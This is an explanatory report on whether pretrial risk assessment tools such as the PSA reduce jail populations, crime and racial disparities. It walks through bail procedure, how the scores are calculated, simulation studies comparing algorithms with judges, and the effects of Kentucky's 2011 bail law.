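# Do pretrial risk assessments reduce jail populations, crime and racial disparities?

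## How pretrial release works and what a risk score adds

A pretrial risk assessment is a formula that turns facts about an arrested person, mostly criminal history and age, into a score for the risk that the person will miss court or be arrested again before trial. Many American courts give these scores to judges, who decide whether the person goes home or stays in jail while the case is open. The question is whether jail populations, crime and racial disparities fell once courts began using the scores.

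Researchers had predicted large, simultaneous reductions in jail populations, crime and racial disparities, based on simulations that compared algorithms with judges' past decisions. When courts adopted risk scores, the reductions were smaller and uneven, with none in some places, and some did not last. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw the score in some cases and not in others, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020) found in preliminary data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

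Local jails held 658,700 people in the middle of 2024, and 450,700 of them (68%) had not been convicted, according to *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng 2026), the official federal count.

### From booking to the bail decision

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. The officers can write him a citation and send him home, or book him into jail. If they book him, a court official soon decides whether he can leave while his case is open, and on what terms. Judges typically have only a few minutes for each decision, according to *The Economics of Bail and Pretrial Detention* (Liu, Nunn and Shambaugh, 2018).

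Places run this step differently. In Maryland, a commissioner who is not a lawyer makes the first decision, usually within hours of booking, and if the defendant is still in jail, a judge reviews it, typically within a few days (Jelveh and Becker, *What Is Bail For?*). In the Utah counties that *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied, a judge makes the first decision from an electronic file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. Dane County holds a live hearing, where the lawyers sometimes tell the judge about the defendant's job, family or record.

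Judges have much the same choices everywhere. Non-financial release lets the defendant leave without paying first. The most common form is release on own recognizance, in which he promises to come back to court. The judge can also add supervision or set an unsecured bond, which the defendant owes only if he breaks the terms. Cash bail is an amount he must pay before he can leave. If the judge orders detention, the defendant cannot pay to get out.

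Suppose the judge sets bail at $5,000. The man can pay the court the full amount and get it back if he appears as required. Or he can pay a commercial bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically 10%, or $500 in this case, and the agent becomes liable to the court for the $5,000 if he fails to appear. Some judges let defendants deposit the 10% with the court instead. If he cannot raise $500, he stays in jail, perhaps for weeks or months, although the judge has formally granted him release.

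Much pretrial detention happens because defendants do not pay bail. Liu and colleagues report that in the 75 largest urban counties between 1990 and 2009, judges refused release outright to fewer than one in ten defendants charged with felonies (the more serious crimes), yet about four in ten were not released before trial. In Maryland, nonpayment accounted for 86% of pretrial detention before the state changed its bail rules in 2017.

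Courts sometimes set unaffordable bail on purpose. Jelveh and Becker distinguish courts that set bail high to hold someone they consider dangerous from courts that mean to release a defendant but set bail above what he can pay, often without knowing what that is. Learning that a defendant is low risk may lead a judge to drop an amount that was high by accident, but a judge who set it high on purpose has already estimated the danger, and a score has to change that judge's mind.

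A defendant may also stay in jail even when the judge requires no money. He may have broken the terms of release in another case, or need a psychiatric evaluation, or immigration officers may want to begin deportation proceedings. Imai and colleagues, writing about Utah, therefore use "release" to mean the judge's decision, whether or not the defendant leaves jail. Other researchers count the people who actually left.

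### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used pretrial risk assessment. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed it and first piloted it in Kentucky in 2013. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have since adopted it statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a national initiative that helps courts use the tool, lists these states along with well over a hundred counties and cities in *Implementing the PSA*.

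The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) argued for risk scores on the grounds that courts kept low-risk people in jail because they could not pay, while often releasing high-risk people. If that is right, ranking defendants more accurately by risk would let a court release more people and still see less crime. The foundation assembled records of 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions to find the facts that best predicted trouble.

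It settled on nine inputs. One is age, and the other eight are usually described as criminal history, although one of them is whether the current charge is violent. In most places staff look the facts up in databases without interviewing the defendant. Each fact adds points to up to three separate totals. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

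| Input | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction; prior felony conviction (two inputs) | 1 for either or both | 1 for each | 1 for either or both |
| Prior violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
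| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The totals for failure to appear and new arrest each convert to a score from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. The total for violence becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at 4 points or more.

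Suppose the man arrested for shoplifting has another theft case open, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a lesser crime), and one missed court date last year. For failure to appear, he gets 1 point for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. His violence total is 2, which is too low for a flag. If he had been two years older with no case pending, his new-arrest score would have been 2 instead of 5. A man of 40 with a clean record and a murder charge gets the lowest score on both scales and no flag.

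The formula doesn't use race, gender or income. Because it leaves out income, the score doesn't indicate whether the man can raise $500. Judges can already get most of the information it does use by looking up criminal records. The PSA adds a fixed weighting of those facts, which is based on a very large number of earlier cases and is the same for every defendant.

### From score to recommendation

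To help judges act on PSA scores, each court system draws up a decision-making framework, a local table that converts the scores into a recommendation to release, supervise or detain. New Orleans's table has five risk levels, each with its own recommendation. A defendant who scores 4 for failure to appear can be placed anywhere from level 2 to level 5, depending on the new-arrest score, and a violence flag moves a defendant up one level. The PSA is the same across the country, but two people with the same scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

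The tables have also changed. In 2018 the funder replaced the decision-making framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, which is used only after a judge has decided that release is appropriate. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's 2021 guidance, *Responsible Use of the PSA*, urges courts with older tables to switch and to remove any recommendation of detention or money bail. It also opposes automatic increases for serious charges. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that many jurisdictions still want guidance for cases like the murder charge above. Judges in early-adopting and recently adopting jurisdictions may therefore receive quite different advice, even though both use the PSA.

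Other tools use different facts. Agencies in Virginia have used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), which has eight inputs and a maximum of 14 points, for more than two decades. Under the manual, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), defendants get points for unemployment and a history of drug abuse, which the PSA leaves out, but none for youth. Staff normally need to interview the defendant, and the result is a single risk level from 1 to 6 that combines the risk of missing court and of being arrested again. The shoplifting defendant would be at level 2 if he had a job and no history of drug abuse, and at level 4 if he had no job and a history of drug abuse. Virginia plans to replace the VPRAI with the PSA statewide by the end of 2028, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services'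 *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

Judges may follow, change or ignore either tool's recommendation. A decision that departs from it is called an override. An override can be harsher than the recommendation, such as cash bail when the recommendation was release, or more lenient. Judges often have information that the formula lacks, especially the police account of the arrest.

### What the studies measure

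The release rate is the share of defendants who leave jail before trial within a stated time, often three days. Jelveh and Becker chose three days in Maryland because that window covers both the commissioner's decision and the judge's review. The non-financial release rate instead measures how often judges require no money up front.

Failure to appear means missing a required court date. Researchers usually identify it from the court's response. Under the PSA's definition, a missed date counts only if the court issued a warrant or something similar. Pretrial rearrest is an arrest for a new offence while the first case is open. Researchers usually use it as a proxy for crime, though it leaves out offences that do not lead to an arrest.

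Definitions of rearrest vary. The PSA's definition includes citations and summonses as well as arrests in which police take the person into custody. The Utah researchers counted only offences that can carry incarceration. Virginia's "public safety rate", 96% in fiscal year 2025, is the share of people finishing pretrial supervision whose bail no court revoked over a new arrest, so it shouldn't be compared with rearrest rates from other states.

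Researchers can observe missed court dates and new arrests only among people who were released, and can only estimate what the people in jail would have done. They call this the selective labels problem. The rate of misconduct also depends on the denominator. Suppose a court releases 50 of every 100 defendants and police rearrest 10 of them, and the next year it releases 60 and police rearrest 12. The rearrest rate among released defendants is 20% in both years, but the rate among all defendants rises from 10% to 12%.

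A racial disparity is a difference between racial groups in an outcome such as release, whatever its cause. A gap can close because courts treat one group better or the other worse.

The jail population is the number of people in jail on a given day, which is different from the release rate. It depends on how many people enter and how long they stay. Cushman's *Preventing Jail Crowding*, a guide for jail administrators, gives the formula as a year's admissions times the average stay in days, divided by 365.

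The three-day release rate and the jail population can change by very different amounts, as a hypothetical jail shows. It books 100 people a day, of whom 60 stay one day, 30 stay ten days and 10 stay a hundred days. On any given day it holds 60 × 1 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 1,360 people. The long-stay group makes up a tenth of bookings but 1,000 of the people held. If judges began releasing ten of the 30 people in the middle group after one day, the share of people who leave within three days would rise from 60% to 70%, which would count as a large effect in a study of release. But each of those ten people would spend only nine fewer days in jail, so the population would fall by 90, or less than 7%, to 1,270. Cutting the longest stays from 100 days to 90 would lower the population by 100 without changing the three-day release rate.

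The pattern is similar in real jails, where the few people who stay for three months or more take up most of the beds, according to the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency. Jails also hold people whom bail decisions do not affect, including the 208,000 whom Zeng counts as already convicted.

All these numbers can change for reasons unrelated to a score. A randomised trial deals with this by selecting at random which cases come with a score. Most courts adopted scores without such a trial, so researchers there have had to rely on quasi-experiments. These estimate cause and effect from an event that the researchers did not assign at random, such as the date a county began using a score. Anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new bail law, can then look like an effect of the score.

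## The predictions: simulations that compared algorithms with judges

Courts record which defendants return to court, so researchers can use a formula to rank past defendants by risk and estimate what would have happened if the court had jailed the highest-risk defendants first. Shima Baradaran and Frank McIntyre did this in *Predicting Violence* (2012), using records of more than 100,000 felony defendants in large urban counties. They concluded that judges could release 25% more defendants while reducing both violent crime and total pretrial crime.

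*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known simulation, compared an algorithm with New York City judges. It estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The working paper appeared in 2017, four years after Kentucky began piloting the PSA, so it could not have prompted the first adoptions. But it made the argument that courts and funders were already relying on far more carefully than anyone had before.

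### The New York cases and the algorithm

The data began with 1,460,462 arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. In about half, no judge had to decide about release, for example because police had issued a ticket to appear in court or the case ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 decisions. About 74% of these defendants were released before trial, and about 15% of those released missed a court date.

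The algorithm was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person has missed court before, and assigns the same predicted risk to everyone on the same branch. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees. The combined model can capture cases where, for example, a missed court date matters a great deal for defendants with one kind of record and very little for those with another. The PSA's points table can barely capture such differences, since a missed date adds the same points whatever else is in the file.

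Kleinberg and colleagues gave the algorithm the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They held back about 200,000 cases for the final test, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of the cases it learns from and then look better than it is when tested on those same cases.

Judges and the algorithm disagreed most visibly about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56.3% of those released missed court. Judges also jailed people whom the algorithm ranked near the bottom for risk. If the rankings are right, a court could reduce both missed court dates and its jail population by jailing more of the first group and releasing a larger number of the second.

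### The missing outcomes

The selective labels problem makes the gain from such a swap hard to measure, and it also affects the algorithm's training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants estimates whether a person will miss court *given that a human expert expected a good outcome*, rather than whether any given person will miss court.

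Suppose two 20-year-old men have identical records. One has his mother in the courtroom, promising to bring him back, and the judge releases him. The other is alone and tells the judge he doesn't intend to return, so the judge jails him. The data don't include the mother's promise or the second man's remark. The algorithm learns from the first man's good behaviour that people with this record are safe to release, and a naive simulation then assumes that releasing the second man would have been harmless too.

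Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using differences between judges. In New York, the judge who hears a case is whoever is sitting in that courtroom on that shift, so defendants are assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less at random. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports a gap in release rates of nearly 25 percentage points between the most lenient fifth of judges and the least lenient fifth. Lenient judges therefore release many people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes for those people are on record.

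A made-up example shows the method, which members of the team named contraction.

1. Judge A is lenient and judge B is strict. Each sees 100 defendants, and because chance decides who sees whom, the two groups are about equally risky.
2. Judge A releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court. Judge B releases 80, and 14 miss court. By jailing ten more people, judge B has avoided four missed court dates.
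3. The researchers take judge A's 90 released defendants and rank them with the algorithm, using only facts that were available at the hearing. They then remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if the court had jailed them. Suppose that seven of those ten did in fact miss court.
4. Now 80 of judge A's 100 defendants remain free, the same number as judge B released, and 11 of them missed court instead of 14. The algorithm has used the ten extra jail places better than judge B did.

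This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the algorithm only jails people whom the most lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed about 7 more defendants in every 100 than the most lenient fifth, and about 10% fewer of their cases involved a missed court date. If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, jailing about 3 more in every 100 would have achieved the same reduction, and jailing 7 more would have roughly doubled it.

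Contraction starts from a lenient judge's decisions and tests only whether an algorithm can better choose which additional defendants to jail. It provides no evidence on releasing the kind of defendant whom every judge jails. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there may be no lenient judge to learn from. The method also assumes that the lenient judge is no better than a stricter one at reading people in court. If she is unusually perceptive, the defendants she releases are safer than their records suggest, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

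### What the headline figures count

The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% come from a broader simulation that reranked everyone, including people the judges had jailed. The researchers used real outcomes for people released by both the algorithm and the judge, but for people released only by the algorithm, they estimated outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded facts. The figures therefore depend on the assumption that jailed people would have behaved like those released defendants, which contraction does not require.

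The two figures are also alternatives, so a court could not achieve both in full. It could choose either one or something in between, such as moderate drops in both jailing and misconduct.

"Crime" in these figures means failure to appear. New York law at the time directed judges to consider the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so Kleinberg and colleagues trained the main algorithm on that outcome and used "crime" as shorthand for it. The 24.7% reduction is a fall from about 11.3 missed appearances per 100 defendants to about 8.5, so the abstract is not a forecast of a quarter fewer offences. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes the result more exactly, as better prediction of failure to appear, but it also calls the models simple, which is wrong because they are boosted trees.

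Kleinberg and colleagues also report that simulated rearrests fell in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. These results are the better evidence for anyone mainly concerned with public safety. But the reduction would be among defendants awaiting trial, who account for only part of a city's crime.

The 41.9% fall in "jailing" is a fall in the share of defendants who stay in jail, from about 26 in every 100 to about 15, not in the jail population.

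The racial result is weaker than the abstract suggests. Black and Hispanic defendants made up about 82% of all defendants in the data and about 89% of those who were jailed. Under the algorithm's ordinary ranking, their share of the jailed was about 90%, so better prediction did not narrow the gap by itself. In one constrained version, the algorithm released defendants from each racial group at the same rate, which brought the Black and Hispanic share of the jailed down to 82%. Missed court dates still fell by about 23%, nearly as much as without the constraint.

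A court can therefore greatly reduce disparity with a small loss of accuracy, but to release equal shares of each group, it would have to apply different risk cut-offs to defendants of different races. The PSA leaves race out, and a decision-making framework like New Orleans's applies one table to everybody, so courts did not go on to adopt the kind of tool that narrowed the gap in the simulation.

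### Three objections, and how far the replies go

Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, argued in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that such comparisons can make judges look worse at prediction than they are. Her objections concern money bail, judges' aims and information missing from the data.

Whether a defendant was released is a poor measure of the risk the judge predicted. When a judge means to release a defendant but sets bail higher than he can pay, the data record a low-risk man in jail. The simulation counts this as a misjudgement of his risk, when the judge actually misjudged how much he could pay. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues redefined the decision as release on recognizance versus any bail at all, and the algorithm still did better. This takes the defendant's ability to pay out of the comparison, but setting a modest bail is not the same as predicting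 that someone will flee.

Ludwig and Mullainathan describe an older study by Gottfredson, who asked judges in Essex County, New Jersey, in 1977 and 1978 to write down how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those predictions and what happened was about 0.2, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The judges made these predictions at sentencing and over a much longer period than a pretrial case lasts, so they bear on bail only indirectly. But they suggest that judges' low accuracy is not just a result of inferring their predictions from release decisions.

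Stevenson's second objection was that judges have aims besides preventing missed court dates. A judge may jail a man who is sure to return because he has threatened a witness, or release a riskier woman because she has small children at home. An algorithm that predicts only failure to appear will do better than such a judge on missed court dates, but she was not trying only to prevent those. The findings on violent crime and race were the first reply to this objection, since those are two of the other aims judges are most likely to have.

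Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ran a more general test on the same New York cases. They checked whether any set of aims, combined with any private information the judge might have had, could make her decisions consistent with accurate predictions. If some combination could, they did not count her as making prediction mistakes. They tested the 25 judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. They used the lenient judges' cases to put an upper limit on how often the defendants each judge jailed would have missed court.

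At least 20% of the 25 judges failed. The share depends on which facts the researchers allowed to affect a judge's aims directly, as well as through risk. It was 24% if they allowed none or only race, 20% if they allowed race and age, and 32% if they allowed race and a felony charge. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* gave the 32% figure when it reported on Rambachan's research. These shares include a correction for running many tests at once. Without it, about half of the judges failed. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted rearrest as well as missed court dates, at least 64% failed.

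The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. All of the largest errors concerned people in the top two or bottom two tenths of predicted risk, and most concerned Black defendants. In the middle of the range, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate prediction. A risk score would therefore help most in the clearest cases, where one might have expected experienced judges to need it least.

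This claim is narrower than the one in the 2018 abstract, and more robust. The true share could be higher than 20%, but some set of aims and private information could explain the decisions of most of the 25 judges. The 20% minimum also depends on the assumption that no facts missing from the data, such as family ties, change both a defendant's risk and how much the judge minds jailing him. If some do, a judge with good predictions could fail the test. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and their own assumptions about the judges' aims. They also note that all their cases predate New York's substantial changes to its bail law in 2019.

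The remaining objection is the selective labels problem, that people in jail may be riskier than the released people who look like them in the data. Contraction is the main reply, but Kleinberg and colleagues added another. They trained a second algorithm to predict from the recorded facts whom a judge would jail, then let it make the decisions. It did better than the judges it imitated. The algorithm had no access to a defendant's demeanour or to anything his lawyer said, so if judges were making good use of such things, removing them should have made the decisions worse. Much of what judges respond to in the courtroom therefore seems unrelated to a defendant's risk.

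Rambachan and Ludwig used a different check, which assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than similar released ones instead of comparing judges with each other. Even when they allowed jailed defendants to be several times as risky, a large fraction of the judges failed the test.

The claim that some judges mispredict holds up fairly well against these objections. The size of the benefit from an algorithm is much less certain, because it depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone who would have returned to court. Rambachan and Ludwig compared a statistical release rule with the judges who had failed their test, using many different values for that harm and judging each side by its worst plausible result. The rule did better for most values, but for those between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale it brought no improvement or did worse. No single percentage can therefore describe the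 rule's benefit, even compared with the judges who predicted worst.

### Laypeople against COMPAS

A different criticism was that algorithms don't predict better than people. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, two computer scientists, tested COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that courts have used for more than a million defendants, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited 400 people online, gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

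Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether it was right, so people could learn how common reoffending was and which facts went with it. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, the algorithms did clearly better than people. The algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more facts, and in all three other datasets the researchers tried.

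The altered conditions are closer to a courtroom. A bail judge has a file with a lot of information, rarely learns promptly what happened to the people she released, and never learns what the people she jailed would have done. Gigerenzer's *Psychological AI* still repeats the original result without this qualification, saying that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

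The part of Dressel and Farid's study that holds up is its finding that two facts predicted new crimes as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 variables and combines them in a way its makers do not disclose. This weakens the case for paying for a complicated proprietary tool, but it supports using a short public checklist like the PSA. It also fits the evidence from the imitation algorithm, where judges seemed to lose accuracy because they were inconsistent, not because they lacked a sophisticated model. However, the experiment covered new crimes over two years, whereas a bail judge has to predict what will happen in the weeks or months before a case ends.

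### From a ranking to a decision

All of these simulations assume that every defendant the algorithm ranks above a cut-off goes to jail and everyone below it goes home. Rambachan and Ludwig state this assumption explicitly. They compare the judges' record with what would happen if a judge followed the tool "with 100% fidelity as a thought exercise", and add that in practice judges will make the final decision.

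No court has handed over the decision in this way, and courts' decisions can differ greatly from a tool's recommendations. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined 1,990 cases from Prince William County, Virginia, between 2016 and 2019. By the paper's reconstruction, the VPRAI recommended detaining 13% of the defendants, while the court detained 52%.

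A judge who overrides the score because she has learned something real about the defendant can do better than either would alone, but overriding it on a hunch brings back the inconsistency that the simulation had removed and loses some or all of the predicted gain. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses a randomised trial of the PSA to estimate how the tool would perform without a judge. Where the tool's recommendations differed from the judge's own decisions, they tended to be harsher, so following them more closely would have meant more cash bail.

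The tools that courts adopted also differ from the one that was simulated. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated boosted trees that they had fitted to New York's own defendants. Most courts adopted a points table with eight or nine inputs, which other researchers had fitted to cases from elsewhere, and then applied a local framework to its scores that no simulation had tested. The simulation held the release rate or the rate of missed court dates constant, but the committees that set the cut-offs in those frameworks did not choose them to do either.

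In 2021, Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the five researchers on the 2018 study, accepted much of this. They wrote that algorithms in criminal justice had often been less helpful than people had hoped, that some were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and that many had done harm. They blamed "shoddy construction" rather than the idea itself. They argued that builders too often ignore information and aims that judges have but the data don't capture, and fail to study how people respond to predictions. They still thought that bad algorithms were easier to fix than fallible judges.

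They remain optimistic. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), written with Rambachan, they estimated the return on public money spent on algorithms in several fields, including criminal justice, and found in each case that the savings to government would more than cover the cost. They called for more spending on developing and testing the programmes rather than expanding them straight away.

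In New York City, the Crime Lab at the University of Chicago, which Ludwig helps to lead, worked with the firm Luminosity on a new release assessment, analysing over 1.6 million cases to find the best predictors of court appearance. The behavioural design group ideas42 (2021) joined the project to work on how judges would use the result, and the first problem it listed with the city's existing assessment was that judges might ignore it. Experience in Kentucky had already shown how much this could matter. Judges there released more people without bail when the law first required them to consider a risk score, but then drifted back towards their old habits.

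## Kentucky: a statewide mandate whose effects faded

Kentucky had been scoring defendants for 35 years before its legislature required judges to consider the scores. In 1976 the state abolished commercial bail bonding and created an agency to interview people in jail and advise judges on release. Its staff first used a points scale from a 1961 New York project, which counted a defendant's job, local ties and criminal record. In 2009 outside researchers tested the agency's scale and found that its risk levels were strongly associated with missed court dates and new arrests. Their suggestions led to a 12-question form that sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. By January 2013, according to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), the agency had 294 employees, worked in all 120 counties and had to interview everyone arrested for a bailable offence within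 24 hours.

Judges did not use the scores consistently, according to a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018). In 2011 the legislature tried to change that with *House Bill 463*, mostly to save money. Researchers at Pew had described Kentucky's prison population as the fastest-growing in the country, and it cost taxpayers nearly $440 million a year. The General Assembly's official record shows that the bill passed the House by 97 votes to 2 and the Senate by 38 to 0, and that the governor signed it on 3 March, less than three weeks after its introduction. It took effect on 8 June 2011.

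Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines what happened when Kentucky made a risk score part of the bail decision statewide. It finds that judges changed how they set bail, but that few extra people got out of jail and the change wore off.

### What the law required

House Bill 463 (HB 463) required judges to release low-risk defendants on recognizance or on an unsecured bond. The same default applied to moderate-risk defendants, but judges also had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The law was meant to make cash bail the exception for both groups.

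The wording left judges a lot of room. In the bail section of the law, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the default applies to a defendant who "poses low risk of flight", is likely to appear and is not likely to be a danger to others. The judge decides whether a defendant meets those conditions, and the section did not mention the score. Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) brought it in less directly. It required the state Supreme Court to write guidelines for defendants whose assessments showed moderate or high risk, and judges had to consider those guidelines when they set the terms of supervision.

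In July 2012, the legislature amended the bail section, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, so that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" along with other listed factors. The amendment also limited the default to defendants whom the agency had interviewed, assessed and identified. A judge could still conclude that a defendant with a "low" score was not low risk. The requirement to consider the assessment was still in the law in 2024, when a bill in the Kentucky General Assembly proposed to delete it and to require regular checks of the tool's accuracy across racial groups.

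Judges could also depart from the default with little effort. The statute requires a written order when a judge refuses a defendant the credit towards bail that the same law created. Kentucky Pretrial Services read the law more broadly, as allowing financial bonds only if the judge documented that the defendant was a flight risk or a danger.

That credit was one of several changes to pretrial detention that were unrelated to risk scores. Defendants earned $100 towards their bail for each day or part of a day they spent in jail, unless they had certain serious convictions or the judge found them a flight risk or a danger. If the man arrested for shoplifting had been held in Kentucky on $500 bail, he could not have used a bail agent, because the state has none, but he would have earned his release by the fifth day. For people charged only with misdemeanours, the law capped bail at the maximum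 fine plus court costs. It also let police issue citations instead of making arrests for some misdemeanours, so some people never reached a jail. The rest of the bill changed the law on drug offences, parole, probation and much else.

### How Stevenson measured the effect

Stevenson had records of 1,030,732 cases from 2009 to 2016, a period that includes both HB 463 (June 2011) and the switch to the PSA (July 2013).

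Simply comparing the years before and after each date would also pick up everything else that changed in Kentucky over those years. Stevenson instead looked for sharp breaks in the time trends, a method called regression discontinuity in time. For release, it works roughly as follows.

1. Put all the cases in order of booking date, and work out the release rate for each week or month.
2. Fit one trend to the period before 8 June 2011 and another to the period after it.
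3. Compare the two trends on 8 June itself. The gap between them is the estimated effect.

If the release rate had already been rising by a tenth of a point each month, the first trend would capture that rise, and there would be no jump in June. Slow changes in the judges, police or economy can't produce a sudden gap, because people booked in late May and in mid-June faced much the same conditions.

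The break in the release rate in June 2011 is best read as the combined effect of HB 463's pretrial provisions, because the law made many changes on the same day besides mandating risk assessments. The cap on misdemeanour bail would tend to raise the release rate even if no judge ever looked at a score. The citation rule would tend to lower it by removing some of the least serious cases from the count. Kentucky Pretrial Services recorded a 10% fall in the number of defendants arrested after the law passed, so the citation rule's effect may have been large. Researchers can adjust for charges and criminal records, but not for differences that were not recorded.

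The method has other limits. Judges had known since March that the law was coming, and any who changed their practice early would make the break look smaller. The method is also less reliable further from June 2011, when more events other than the law could explain changes in the release rate. Kentucky's staff were already scoring defendants before 2011, so the first break measures the effect of moving from an optional score to a required one with a default attached, and the second measures the effect of replacing one score with another. The effect might be larger or smaller in a county that had never used a score.

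### Free release mostly replaced bail that people could pay

The levels before and after HB 463 were as follows.

| Outcome | Before HB 463 | After HB 463 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-financial release | 21% | 34% | +13 |
| Release within three days | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| Failure to appear | 7.6% | 9.6% | +2.0 |
| Pretrial rearrest | 7.3% | 8.0% | +0.7 |

In response to the law, judges increased the share of defendants they released without requiring money by more than half. But the share of defendants who left jail within three days rose by only 4 percentage points.

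Non-financial release rose more than total release because many of the defendants who received it would otherwise have paid bail. Before the law, 63 of every 100 defendants got out within three days, and judges had granted non-financial release to 21 of them. If we assume that everyone granted non-financial release left promptly, the other 42 paid. After the law, 67 got out, 34 without paying and 33 by paying. So about nine of the 13 additional people granted non-financial release would have paid bail and gone home within three days anyway. The law helped them and their families, who no longer had to find the money, but releasing them without payment didn't free up any jail beds.

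This is what one would expect if judges already had a rough sense of risk. Judges tend to set low bail for defendants they think are harmless, so a default for low- and moderate-risk defendants is most likely to reach people who could already get out. People who stay in jail more often have high bail, and a judge who set it high on purpose has the most reason to override the default.

The Intercept (2020) reports that non-financial release rose more among defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk, so the law reached its intended targets. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, the share of defendants actually released rose from 76% to 85% in the low-risk group and from 59% to 67% in the moderate-risk group. In 2011, 51% of high-risk defendants were released.

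These before-and-after comparisons don't adjust for trends, so they aren't directly comparable to Stevenson's 4-point figure. The agency also seems to have counted non-financial release differently, since the rates it reported, which rose from 50% to 66%, are far above hers. Its 16-point increase is similar to her 13-point increase.

The agency's breakdown would look much the same whether or not judges followed its recommendations, although the agency took it as evidence that they did. A low-risk defendant who pays $200 to get out counts as released, even though the judge rejected the recommendation of free release. Stevenson and Doleac looked at the judges' own decisions instead. The median judge followed the default of requiring no money up front for just 37% of the defendants in these two groups. Some judges granted free release to more than 70% of these defendants, and others almost never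 did.

They also estimated that if judges had followed the default every time, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, from 63% to 100%, instead of by 4. Judges could not have achieved all of that gain, because some low-risk defendants stay in jail on a warrant or a hold in another case, whatever the bail judge decides. But even if a third of it was unattainable, judges passed up most of the rest.

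### Missed court dates and new arrests went up

Supporters of the law had some evidence that releasing more defendants would not make the public less safe. The Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2020), the state's public defender agency, presents an analysis of 135,151 cases from July 2009 to April 2011 in four Kentucky jurisdictions. Failure rates were consistent across the jurisdictions regardless of their release rates, and the department concluded that courts could safely release low- and moderate-risk defendants.

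The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a jurisdiction that releases many people may have less risky defendants. If so, a stricter court could not release as many without raising its failure rate. And even if the failure rate stayed constant, releasing more people would mean more failures.

Stevenson found that both kinds of misconduct rose, rearrest from 7.3% to 8.0% and failure to appear from 7.6% to 9.6%. In the text she describes the increase in failure to appear as about 3 points, but her table shows 2, so the lower figure is safer to quote.

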